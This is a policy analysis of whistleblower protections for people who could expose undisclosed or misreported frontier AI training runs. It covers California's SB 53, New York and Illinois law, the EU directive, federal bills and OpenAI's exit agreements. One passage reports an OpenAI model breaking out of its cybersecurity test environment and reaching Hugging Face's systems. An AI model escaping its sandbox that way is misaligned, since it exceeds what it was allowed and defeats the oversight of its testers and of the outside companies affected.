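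LawAI objects that these thresholds will deter whistleblowers. On its reading, a risk of 49 deaths is too small to report, and a cyberattack directed by a human falls outside the definition however large it is. Hundreds of deaths from one model might not count either if they happened in separate incidents. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) argues that whistleblowers would have to show a foreseeable and material risk, not just a good-faith concern. This overstates the burden a little, since employees need only reasonable cause to believe, which falls well short of proof. But the statute doesn't specify how likely the risk must be, so an employee has to guess how a court would treat, say, a 1% chance of a disaster.

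Hiding a training run does not in itself create a catastrophic risk. An employee would also need to know, for example, that the undisclosed model had given useful help with a pathogen in testing. Safety staff might know that, but a cluster engineer probably would not.

It is also unclear who counts as a covered employee. LawAI points out that critical safety incidents include unauthorised access to a model's parameters that causes loss of property, so everyone who works on information security is arguably responsible for addressing their risk. A narrow reading might cover only the safety team members who deal with catastrophic risk. Another difference in wording gives the broad reading some support. The developer's own duty to report such access arises only when it causes death or bodily injury, while the Labor Code definition also includes loss of property and so covers more incidents and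 more of the people who guard against them.

### Where a report can go

The short list of recipients for a danger report omits the Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives the companies' own incident reports and quarterly summaries. An employee with evidence of a violation can still report it to that office, because section 1102.5 covers reports to any government agency.

Luskin notes that "federal authority" may not include a member of Congress, and that the statute does not specify whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. The second ambiguity matters little because the federal Attorney General is presumably a federal authority. Neither section explicitly protects a disclosure to the press or the public, even in an emergency.

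Both kinds of report can go through the California Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. The hotline has a limited confidentiality requirement, although LawAI criticises the outside channels for having none. Officials must keep the caller's identity and employer confidential during the initial review, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators. SB 53 also exempts covered employees' reports from the state's public records law. It does not expressly exempt other employees' reports, although older exemptions for investigations may apply.

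### The anonymous internal channel

Large frontier developers must give covered employees a "reasonable internal process" for anonymously reporting dangers and SB 53 violations. The company must give the employee who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused in the report.

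The quarterly rule could help against a false filing, because directors may not know the filing is false. But it is slow enough that a 58-day training run could start and finish between two reports.

LawAI points out that an employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel but needs reasonable cause to claim protection from retaliation. Suppose a member of the safety team hears at lunch that the company left a month of reinforcement learning out of its total. The employee has seen no logs or invoices but sincerely believes it and sends an anonymous message. If the company identifies and dismisses the employee, a court might decide that a lunchtime rumour was not reasonable cause. The employee would then have no claim under section 1107.1, despite having used the channel as the law intended.

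Companies may well be able to work out who wrote a message. SB 53 does not explicitly stop them from trying, and a message that gives the true size of a run narrows the possible authors to those who knew it, perhaps eight people. The legislature could remove the mismatch by protecting any good-faith report made through the channel. That would protect some mistaken reports too, but they would do little harm because they would stay inside the company.

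SB 53 guarantees access to the reporting channel only for covered employees. LawAI argues that section 1102.5 would protect any employee who manages to report a violation through the channel, because the people who run it have authority to discover violations. But a company might refuse to let employees who aren't covered use it. LawAI also warns that a company could put the channel in the hands of its own lawyers, who have a duty to the company rather than to the person reporting.

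### Four people who know about the same run

Suppose a developer with revenue above $500 million trains a model with 1.12 × 10^26 FLOP, records the total internally as 8 × 10^25 by leaving out all the later training, and releases the model without publishing a framework or a transparency report. Assume that the compute used to generate text counts toward SB 53's threshold, so the company is a large frontier developer in breach of the law. Four people in California each know part of what happened.

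| Person | Protection under California law | Safe recipients | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster engineer at the developer | Yes, against the developer | Any government agency, a boss, a colleague who can investigate | Whether chips and dates alone give reasonable cause |
| Contractor working for the developer | Only if the law treats the contractor as an employee | The same, if so | The contractor's true employment status |
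| Employee of an outside evaluator | Against the evaluator, but not the developer | Any government agency, the evaluator's managers | Whether the developer's own compliance staff count as recipients |
| Cloud provider's account manager | Against the cloud provider, but not the developer | Any government agency, the provider's managers | Whether billing records alone give reasonable cause |

The engineer has the strongest position because an ordinary employee reporting a violation does not need to be a covered employee or prove that the model is dangerous. The engineer may still find it hard to defend the belief that the run crossed the threshold. Someone who saw 50,000 chips busy for 58 days would calculate about 10^26 FLOP assuming 40% utilisation, but only 7.5 × 10^25 assuming 30%, which is below the threshold. A colleague's token count or a log of the later training would make the belief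 much easier to defend.

Protection also depends on location. LawAI notes that the California Labor Code applies only to employment contracts under California law, while many large data centres are in other states. A technician doing the same job for the same developer in Texas could not rely on the Texas Whistleblower Act, which covers only public employees.

Earlier drafts of SB 53 covered contractors, but the final version does not. However, a person whose contract calls them a contractor may still legally be an employee. Under Labor Code section 2775, a worker is generally an employee unless the hiring company shows that the worker is free from the company's control, does work outside the company's usual business, and has an independent trade in that kind of work. Someone who spends a year fine-tuning models for an AI developer is unlikely to be doing work outside the developer's usual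 business, so they may qualify as an employee. The statute has many exceptions, including some for professional services and for dealings between businesses, and a contractor might have to litigate to find out whether they are an employee.

When a staffing agency sends a contractor to a developer, the agency is the contractor's employer, and the developer may be a joint employer. In *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises developers to ensure that their contractors and service providers follow compliant practices, because California takes a broad view of who is an "employee" and of when a company is liable as a joint employer. This advice suggests that employers' lawyers do not regard the exclusion of contractors as complete.

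LawAI is right that SB 53 gives evaluation providers no protection, but their employees have some under section 1102.5. In *McVeigh v. Recology San Francisco* (2013), a California appeals court held that the section covers reports about violations by third parties, not just by the employer. An evaluator's employee who reports the developer to the Attorney General should therefore have a claim if the evaluator fires them for it.

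Nothing in these sections stops the developer from cancelling the evaluator's contract. An organisation that depends on a few developers for access and income may decide not to let its staff report, for fear of losing both. A self-employed evaluator who is genuinely independent has no protection.

The account manager at the cloud company is in much the same legal position. The company may be more tempted to retaliate, because a run of this size could bring in nearly $140 million at the price assumed earlier. Account managers also have more trouble showing that they held the belief the law requires, because billing records rarely show what the chips were for. The people best able to supply records that the developer cannot alter therefore have weaker protection than the developer's own staff.

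### How the September amendments changed the bill

California's legislature first passed a broader bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. Its whistleblower rules applied to developers and their contractors and subcontractors. LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session* summarises the bill as protecting employees who reported non-compliance or an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. An early version of SB 53 also let any employee report a "critical risk" or false statements about how the developer managed it (California Legislature, *SB 53*).

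The July 2025 version of the bill covered employees and contractors, according to an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. It would also have barred a developer from using a contract to stop outside firms that help it assess or manage catastrophic risk, or their employees, from reporting a danger or a violation to the Attorney General, a federal authority or the developer. The evaluator in the example would have been free to report, but the developer could still have switched to another firm afterwards.

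Amendments to SB 53 dated 5 September 2025 removed contractors from the new protections, limiting them to covered employees, and the enacted text has no rule for outside firms. The Assembly committee listed the removal of contractors among changes made to address opponents' concerns. It held its hearing on 11 September and warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. Two days later the Senate accepted the amended bill by 29 votes to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). It had passed an earlier version by 37 to 0 in May.

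Critics believe the amendments greatly weakened the law. The San Francisco Public Press found that dozens of lines had changed between 2 and 5 September, and that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, could not recall the details when asked. His office declined to name the people involved. The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers in the technology industry, called the narrower scope concerning, and an early supporter at Oakland Privacy called it disappointing. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, replied that protecting too many people would make it easier to use the law unfairly against companies and would put their trade secrets at risk.

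SB 53 uses the four kinds of critical safety incident to define which employees are covered. Those employees may report a danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, which may lie in the future. In part of its criticism, the Public Press misreads the incidents as the subjects that an employee may report, and so wrongly concludes that in most cases somebody must already have been hurt. It also gives too little weight to section 1102.5, under which staff outside the safety team can report violations.

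Supporters can fairly say that SB 53 widened what people may report. Before 2026, the general statute protected only reports of violations, and developers had few AI-specific legal duties to violate. The sponsors' letter, reproduced in the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), drew on the governor's expert report, which argued that a clearly risky action may break company policy without breaking any law. SB 53 lets covered employees report the risk itself and creates transparency duties whose breach every employee can report. LawAI considers the second change a major success because employees can now go to the authorities to correct misleading statements about safety.

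Before SB 53, federal laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railways already protected reports about safety practices that may be legal. Those laws also cover contractors. Wiener told the Public Press that, as far as he knew, no earlier law had protected such reports, but the Public Press pointed out that these federal laws had.

Public criticism has focused on the definition of a covered employee. That criticism is strongest for danger reports, where the amendments excluded most of the workforce. For misreported training runs, the developer's own employees lost little because they could already rely on section 1102.5. Contractors and outside firms lost more, and leaving them out probably harms the enforcement of training-run reporting more than the definition of a covered employee does.

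### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act no longer has its own whistleblower rules, so insiders have to rely on the state's general law. The original act had a section protecting employees, contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Cooley treats its removal as one of the 2026 changes, while MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* places it in an earlier amendment. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

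New York's Labor Law section 740 is better than California's law in several respects. It covers current and former employees and individual independent contractors working in the employer's business. They may report anything they reasonably believe is a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. LawAI notes that significant harm to even one person can be enough, so a contractor in New York could report a dangerous model without having to estimate whether it might kill 50 people.

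New York law, however, normally requires whistleblowers to make a good-faith effort to notify their employer before going to a public body. If managers deliberately falsified a report, this notice would warn them that somebody knows. The law makes exceptions, including one for people who reasonably believe that notifying a supervisor would lead to the destruction of evidence, but they must be ready to defend that belief later. The RAISE Act also cannot be violated until it takes effect on 1 January 2027, so until then a New York insider would have to point to a violation of another law or to a danger.

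Illinois also has a general Whistleblower Act, which the legislature broadened from January 2025. It protects employees who believe in good faith that an employer's activity violates state or federal law or poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. The act covers reports to a government agency or to a supervisor, officer or director of the company. Its good-faith standard is easier to meet than California's reasonable-cause standard, which would help the employee who acted on the lunchtime rumour. The act does not cover genuinely independent contractors. It could protect Illinois employees who report that their employer has breached any legal duty under SB 315, the state's frontier-AI measure.

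### The European directive and the AI Office's tool

All four people in the example would be better protected if they worked in the European Union. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the Whistleblower Directive of 2019 to reports of breaches of the Act. The directive covers anyone who learns of a breach through work, including employees, self-employed people, shareholders, former staff, and workers at contractors and suppliers. It also covers relatives and colleagues who might suffer retaliation at work, and organisations connected with the whistleblower. An evaluator could therefore challenge a developer that cancelled its contract because one of the evaluator's employees had reported a breach.

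The directive requires whistleblowers to have reasonable grounds to believe that their information was true when they reported it. They can go to an authority without telling their employer first. They can also go public in some circumstances, for example if an authority has failed to take appropriate action in time or there is an imminent danger to the public. Authorities must keep whistleblowers' identities confidential, with narrow exceptions, and normally give them feedback within three months. California has no comparable deadline for its Attorney General.

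The directive's subject matter also fits training-run reporting well. A missing notification is itself a breach of the AI Act, so an insider does not have to show that the model is dangerous. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool on 24 November 2025. Insiders can use it anonymously in any official EU language, and can receive updates and answer follow-up questions through an encrypted inbox. Follow-up questions are important for technical tips because officials may need to ask which cluster or log an engineer meant.

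Until 2 August 2026, however, the directive did not protect people who reported breaches of the AI Act as such. For more than eight months, insiders had a secure way to report but could expect protection only if the breach also fell under another area the directive covers, such as product safety or data protection.

The directive works through national employment and civil law, which seriously limits its geographic reach. An engineer who works for the developer in Dublin can rely on Irish courts. An engineer in San Francisco can send the same tip to the AI Office, but a European whistleblower law is unlikely to stop a California employer from firing them. Most of the researchers who know the size of an American developer's run probably work in the United States and so probably lack the directive's stronger protection.

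### What is known about SB 53's first year

SB 53's whistleblower rules have been in force for nine months, and there is almost no public record of how they have worked. No published court decision appears to have applied section 1107.1, so the meaning of "covered employee" is still unsettled. The Attorney General does not have to publish the first annual summary of whistleblower reports until January 2027.

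That summary may reveal little about misreported runs. It must cover reports from covered employees under the new chapter that the Attorney General has reviewed, so a cluster engineer's tip under section 1102.5 might not appear in it. The figures will be anonymous and aggregated, and the Attorney General must leave out anything that would compromise a covered employee's confidentiality. With so few frontier developers, even a total of two or three reports could point to a particular company.

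It is also uncertain how closely anyone will examine the reports. Before SB 53 passed, the state's Department of Justice, which the Attorney General heads, estimated that it would need about $2 million a year and eight staff to carry out its duties under the bill, and told legislators that it could not absorb the cost without new funding. The Senate Rules Committee wrote in its analysis that the bill did not clearly specify which body would enforce the whistleblower protections.

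## The federal bills and what they would add

A federal whistleblower law could protect people the state laws leave out, such as a data-centre technician in Texas or a contractor in San Francisco. The main proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S.1792 in the Senate and H.R.3460 in the House). Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the Senate bill in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. The Act would forbid retaliation, let people who suffer it bring a claim to the Labor Department and then to federal court, and stop contracts from waiving those rights. It offers no award, unlike the *Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, a separate bill on export controls.

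### What the Act would protect

The Act protects people who pass on information about an "AI violation" or an "AI security vulnerability". An AI violation is either of the following:

- a breach of any federal law or regulation that relates to, or happens during, the development, deployment or use of AI;
- a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

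An AI security vulnerability is a lapse in security that could let someone, including a foreign entity, acquire a state-of-the-art AI system by theft or other means. As in California, a whistleblower needs only a reasonable belief to be protected.

The Act has no computing threshold, and its definition of AI covers almost any machine-learning system, so a claim under it, unlike a claim under section 1107.1, would not depend on the size of the employer's models. The Act also covers current and former employees and independent contractors anywhere in the country, whether or not their work involves safety.

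The Act would protect whistleblowers who report to a regulatory or law-enforcement agency, the Attorney General, or any member or committee of Congress. Inside the company, it would protect reports to a supervisor or to a colleague who the whistleblower reasonably believes can investigate or deal with the problem. Because the Act names Congress, it would avoid the doubt under SB 53 about whether reports to Congress are protected. Whistleblowers would not have to notify their employer first, which New York's law normally requires. The Act would not protect disclosures to the press or the public.

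The danger standard is also easier to meet than California's. Its wording comes from the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which covers federal employees. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that courts have not required an imminent catastrophe before an employee may speak. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. An employee who expected a model to kill 10 people could meet that test but not SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

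### The missing federal duty

The Act protects people who report breaches of federal law, but no federal law specifically requires a developer to report a training run. To be protected, an insider who knows about an undisclosed run would usually have to show some other federal offence, a security lapse or a danger that the company had failed to deal with.

| What the insider reports | Would the Act protect the report? | Reason |
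|---|---|---|
| The company knowingly gave a federal agency half the real FLOP figure | Yes | A materially false statement to a federal agency is a crime |
| The company told no federal agency about a run | Not on that ground alone | No federal law requires it to |
| The company gave an accurate figure, then trained the model for another two months | Probably not | It has no general duty to update a voluntary statement |
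| The company published no transparency report under SB 53 | No, unless a federal breach is also involved | The duty comes from state law |
| Managers ignored tests in which an undisclosed model gave useful help with a pathogen | Probably | The company failed to respond to a specific danger |
| The parameters of an undisclosed state-of-the-art model are on a poorly protected server | Yes | This is a security vulnerability |

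Whistleblowers would therefore be protected if they reported a developer for lying to the government, but might not be if the developer had stayed silent. This gives companies a reason to volunteer nothing, when the purpose of a reporting scheme is to get them to disclose.

The security provision may help expose unreported training runs more than its drafters intended. An engineer who reports that a cutting-edge model is badly protected has to reveal that the model exists, and may need to describe its size to show that it is state of the art. But the report would have to concern a real security problem, and the agency that received it could still do little about the developer's failure to report the training run.

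The Act covers violations of regulations as well as statutes. If the Federal Communications Commission or the Commerce Department later issued a binding reporting rule, the Act would immediately cover missing and false reports, without Congress having to amend it.

### The critique from the AI Whistleblower Initiative

In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill but want Congress to close several gaps. They wrote for the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that helps insiders at AI companies, and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, a think tank.

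Gitau and colleagues object most strongly to the phrase "failure to appropriately respond", which they call unprecedented in federal whistleblower law and would delete. Federal employees who disclose a danger under the 1989 Act do not have to show how their agency handled it. Under the AI bill, they argue, a whistleblower would have to show both that there was a danger and that the company responded inadequately. The bill does not define an appropriate response, and courts could take years to settle what counts as one. In the meantime, a company could point to almost anything it had done, however cosmetic, and argue that the whistleblower had no protection.

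This probably overstates what a whistleblower would have to prove. The reasonable-belief standard applies to the whole definition, so an employee who reasonably believed the response was inadequate would be protected even if it later turned out to be sound. Some such requirement may also be worth keeping, because developers publish assessments of serious dangers from their own models, and the phrase directs protection towards dangers a company is neglecting rather than those it has acknowledged and is handling well.

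But the reasonable-belief standard may not protect an employee who reports a danger before the company has had a chance to respond. Sayidali and colleagues describe a recent case in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Suppose an employee had spotted the weakness beforehand and told a federal agency before any manager knew. The company would not yet have failed to respond. The employee could argue that setting up the test so badly was itself the failure, but a court might disagree.

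Even a same-day warning to a supervisor might fall outside the Act, because the same definition applies to internal reports. Deleting the phrase would fix this, and "substantial and specific" would still exclude vague fears about AI.

Another criticism is that the Act ignores state law, which imposes most of the existing duties. A researcher who reports that a company has broken SB 53 would get no federal protection unless the facts also met another part of the definition. Gitau and colleagues would add violations of state AI laws to the definition and name state regulators and attorneys general as recipients of reports. They note that the 1989 Act protects federal employees who report a violation of "any law, rule, or regulation".

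The main reply is that California, New York and Illinois already have general whistleblower laws that cover breaches of their own statutes, so a federal claim would often duplicate them. The Labor Department would also be in the odd position of handling complaints about state AI laws while the Justice Department has a task force for challenging such laws in court. The second problem is manageable, because the Labor Department would only have to decide whether the employee reasonably believed the company had broken state law, not whether it had.

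The duplication argument fails for some of the people who know most about training runs. An independent contractor in San Francisco might find that a developer has released a model without the transparency report that SB 53 requires. California's section 1102.5 covers that violation but doesn't protect independent contractors, and the federal Act, which does protect them, doesn't cover violations of state AI laws. The technician in Texas also lacks protection, since neither California's law nor Texas's would help. Adding state AI laws to the federal definition would protect both workers.

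Outside evaluators are harder to protect. The Act defines an employer as someone who pays a person for work, so it would stop an evaluation organisation from dismissing a researcher who reported a developer, but not stop the developer from cutting off the organisation's access to its models. Gitau and colleagues add that many evaluations are done under unpaid partnerships, so the researcher has no employment or contracting relationship with the developer. They propose covering anyone, including an organisation, given access by a developer to a non-public system or related safety information under a written agreement. The ban on retaliation would then bind any company that could use a contract to influence that person's work.

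Gitau and colleagues cite two federal precedents. 41 U.S.C. § 4712 protects employees of government contractors, and in *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014) the Supreme Court extended the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a law on corporate fraud, to employees of contractors that work for public companies. These precedents give less support than they suggest. The employees in *Lawson* were suing the contractors that employed them, and section 4712 also covers reprisals against a contractor's own staff. The AI bill already provides that kind of protection. Neither precedent establishes that a client must keep working with a contractor whose employee has reported the client.

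The proposed wording could also discourage outside testing. Developers often choose whether to let outsiders test their models, and some might invite fewer evaluators if ending the arrangement could lead to a lawsuit. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring outside evaluation, though a developer could still replace one evaluator with a more accommodating one. It is also unclear whether the wording would protect the cloud provider's account manager, because a cloud company has the developer's billing records but may not have been given access to its models.

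Gitau and colleagues also want to protect insiders who refuse an order they reasonably believe is illegal, or who help a colleague make a disclosure. The bill does not expressly protect either group, so a Texas researcher who refused an order to enter a false token count on a federal form might have no claim until they reported the order to someone. Gitau and colleagues would also allow public disclosure when official channels had failed or would be futile, or when the danger was imminent and serious. They acknowledge that US law has not previously let employees go directly to the public, although the European directive allows it in similar circumstances.

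### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

A different set of bills would create federal duties for developers. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It includes whistleblower protections from earlier bipartisan bills, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Sayidali and colleagues still consider Grassley's bill the strongest proposal. The sponsors of the 269-page draft later split it into smaller bills, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The rules for the most powerful models went into the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which they introduced on 23 July.

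The bill would create new things to report, but it does not carry over the whistleblower protections. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists nine sections, none of which deals with retaliation.

It also does not require developers to report training runs. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same threshold as SB 53, 10^26 operations including later training. It calls for much the same documents, with the confidential ones going to the Commerce Department. It adds a yearly outside audit of whether large developers follow their safety frameworks. A developer counts as large if, over the previous three years, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. This would cover heavily funded companies that have little to sell yet, including some that fall below SB 53's revenue test of $500 million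 in a single year.

The closest thing to a training notification is a registration statement. A large frontier developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing one, and the Commerce Department would publish a list of the companies that had filed. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not the number, size or dates of its training runs, so a registered company could start another run without telling anyone.

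Even an unregistered company might not have to register until after its training run had ended. Registration would be due 90 days after a developer first qualified as large, or a year after the bill became law if that was later. A company that qualified on the day it started the 58-day run in the earlier example could finish a month before the deadline. The penalty for not registering would be $10,000 a day, so a company that was already overdue and stayed unregistered throughout would owe $580,000 for the run, about 0.4% of the assumed $140 million cost of the chips. The penalty for late transparency reports would be much higher, at up to $1 million a day.

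The FRONTIER Act would forbid knowingly false statements in a transparency report, but only on subjects the report must cover, which do not include total FLOP. It would also set up a confidential channel through which any member of the public could report a critical safety incident. An insider could use it to report stolen parameters or a model that had escaped control, but hiding a training run would not count as a critical safety incident. Officials would have to review every report a developer sent through the channel, but could choose whether to review those from the public.

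The two bills would do more together than separately. If Congress passed both, a developer that lacked a framework or failed to register would be breaking federal law, and Grassley's bill would protect employees and contractors in every state who reported it. Neither bill would cover a training run that a registered company had not disclosed, unless the run also involved a danger, a security lapse or another federal offence.

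There would also be a gap in protection for engineers who talk to the new auditors. The FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers hire a licensed independent verification organisation and give it access to records and staff. An engineer might well tell its inspectors about an unrecorded run, because they would be asking. But Grassley's bill does not include such organisations in its list of recipients, and they are not government agencies. An engineer could argue that the inspectors were working for the employer and had authority to investigate, but it would be safer for Congress to add the organisations to the list.

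### What preemption would do to state-law reports

The Great American AI Act draft would override state laws on how companies build AI models. The override would last three years unless Congress extended it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The FRONTIER Act is narrower. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the bill is aimed at, so the word "new" does not seem meant to spare statutes already in force.

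If the bill passed in that form, an employee who reported a missing SB 53 document would be reporting the breach of a duty that no longer applied. But the bill preserves generally applicable state laws, which should include section 1102.5, so a California engineer could report the missing federal document instead and keep the same protection. General whistleblower laws in New York and Illinois should work similarly.

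It is less certain whether the bill would preempt section 1107.1. The section applies only to frontier developers, so it is hard to call generally applicable, but protection from retaliation is not one of the three subjects the bill would bar states from regulating. Covered employees might keep the section's right to report a catastrophic risk but lose its right to report breaches of SB 53's transparency rules. The bill could have avoided the question by expressly preserving state whistleblower laws.

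The omission of state law from Grassley's bill would matter less if federal duties preempted the state ones, because there would be fewer state violations left to report. But the sponsors appear to have changed course. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan released a new summary calling for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. Insiders would then need to know which state duties were still in force, and those who worked outside the state or as contractors would again have no federal protection for reporting a breach of them.

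### Support, opposition and status

Supporters say insiders at AI companies need a single law written for them. Sen. Chuck Grassley's office reports in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that 22 groups, including the National Whistleblower Center, have backed the bill in a letter. The office argues that restrictive agreements discourage staff from going to the government. Sayidali and colleagues emphasise that many serious AI risks are not yet illegal, so laws that protect only reports of violations do not cover them. Obernolte, who co-sponsors the House version, has said that people who identify threats should be able to speak without fear of retaliation.

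No prominent opponent seems to have publicly argued against Grassley's bill. The most obvious objection is its breadth. Supporters describe it as protection for people building frontier AI, but a bank employee who reported that loan-screening software broke federal lending law could also bring a claim under it. Congress could limit the bill to AI developers and their suppliers, but it would then have to define who counts as a developer or supplier, which has been difficult in California.

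The dispute over preemption is much more open. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade association, who wants one national approach because conflicting state rules are costly, especially for small businesses. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that Congress should match the strongest state protections. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The White House had earlier helped stop a Utah bill that would have let AI whistleblowers sue. Its letter opposed the bill as a whole, and the published quotation does not mention the right to sue.

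Grassley has tried two routes faster than the usual committee process. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. It is unclear whether the amendment will become law. In late September he tried to pass the bill itself by unanimous consent, a procedure that avoids a recorded vote but fails if any senator objects. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) still described the bill as pending on 5 November, so the attempt evidently failed. It is unclear who stopped it or why.

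Senator Rand Paul had blocked another AI bill that month with a single objection. The bill would have required an emergency "kill switch" in advanced AI systems, and Paul argued that Congress should understand the technology better first, as Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports.

As of early December 2026, neither Grassley's bill nor the FRONTIER Act appears to have become law. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a combined floor vote in December, but as of 29 November its sponsors were still rewriting it and had not released the new text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed both chambers by then lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in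 a Congress with a Democratic House majority.

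## Confidentiality agreements and trade secrets

Almost everyone who could expose a misreported training run has signed a confidentiality agreement. Whistleblower laws override these agreements for some reports, but the people who signed them may not know which ones, so an agreement can keep them quiet even if the developer never sues.

### Three kinds of agreement

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) forbids its signers from revealing confidential information. Employees usually sign one when they join a developer, and contractors, evaluators and cloud companies sign similar ones when they start working with the developer. The size of an unannounced training run would nearly always count as confidential, so a cluster engineer who took the contract literally could not tell anyone outside the company about it.

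A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even criticism based only on public information. It could stop a former researcher from saying that a company's published figure for a training run looks too low.

An exit agreement is a contract that a company offers to someone who is leaving, just as that person becomes freer to talk. Usually in return for money, the person gives up legal claims against the company and may also make new promises of secrecy or silence.

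Confidentiality agreements are the main obstacle to exposing a hidden training run, because the evidence comes from inside the company. A former OpenAI employee working at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, made a similar point in a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post about the company's exit agreements. The commenter listed two forces that discourage researchers from criticising developers, putting confidentiality agreements first and informal pressure second. Examples of informal pressure included a developer becoming less willing to collaborate or making life harder for a critic's colleagues.

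### OpenAI's exit agreements

Public debate has concentrated on exit agreements because of how OpenAI used them. From at least 2017, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, the company asked departing staff to promise never to disparage it. The agreement also required them to keep its terms secret and made them liable for any damages from a breach. Later versions put at risk their vested equity, the share in the company they had already earned. AllSides' *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024) reports that people who did not sign fairly quickly risked losing it.

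Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, had left the company by 18 April 2024. *OpenAI Exodus* quotes him as saying he left because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most kinds of work. He refused to sign an exit agreement that would have limited his freedom to criticise OpenAI, which put nearly $2 million of equity at risk, according to Sayidali and colleagues. When simeon_c, a user of the forum LessWrong, suggested that funders compensate him, Kokotajlo replied that the equity was probably at least 85% of what his family would otherwise have owned. He added that he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining. Refusing the exit agreement therefore would not have let him reveal the size of an unannounced training run.

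The news site Vox reported on the agreements on 17 May. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces the reply from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then obtained documents in which Altman and other senior executives had signed off on the equity terms, according to Gizmodo. His signature makes his account harder to accept, although he may have signed without reading the clause.

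On 23 May OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed its exit papers. It promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from the standard papers and to release former employees from existing clauses unless they were mutual, NBC Los Angeles reported. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) therefore described the release as covering a majority of past employees rather than all.

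Some people were still unsure whether they could speak freely. One former employee received a release from the non-disparagement clause but noticed that the secrecy clause still seemed to forbid mentioning it, and asked OpenAI for permission. The METR employee pointed out that the original contract allowed changes only in a document signed by both sides, and that an email did not meet this requirement. By then *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* had listed more than 500 people who might have signed, and found only five who had publicly reported a release. Several people on the list had moved into AI policy or safety testing, where they might have to judge their former employer's reports.

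Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on 4 June 2024. Six of them signed anonymously. They asked AI companies to:

- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks;
- set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- let staff raise concerns publicly as long as they protect trade secrets;
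- refrain from punishing people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The signatories accepted that staff should try an adequate anonymous channel first, but wanted them to remain free to go public until one existed.

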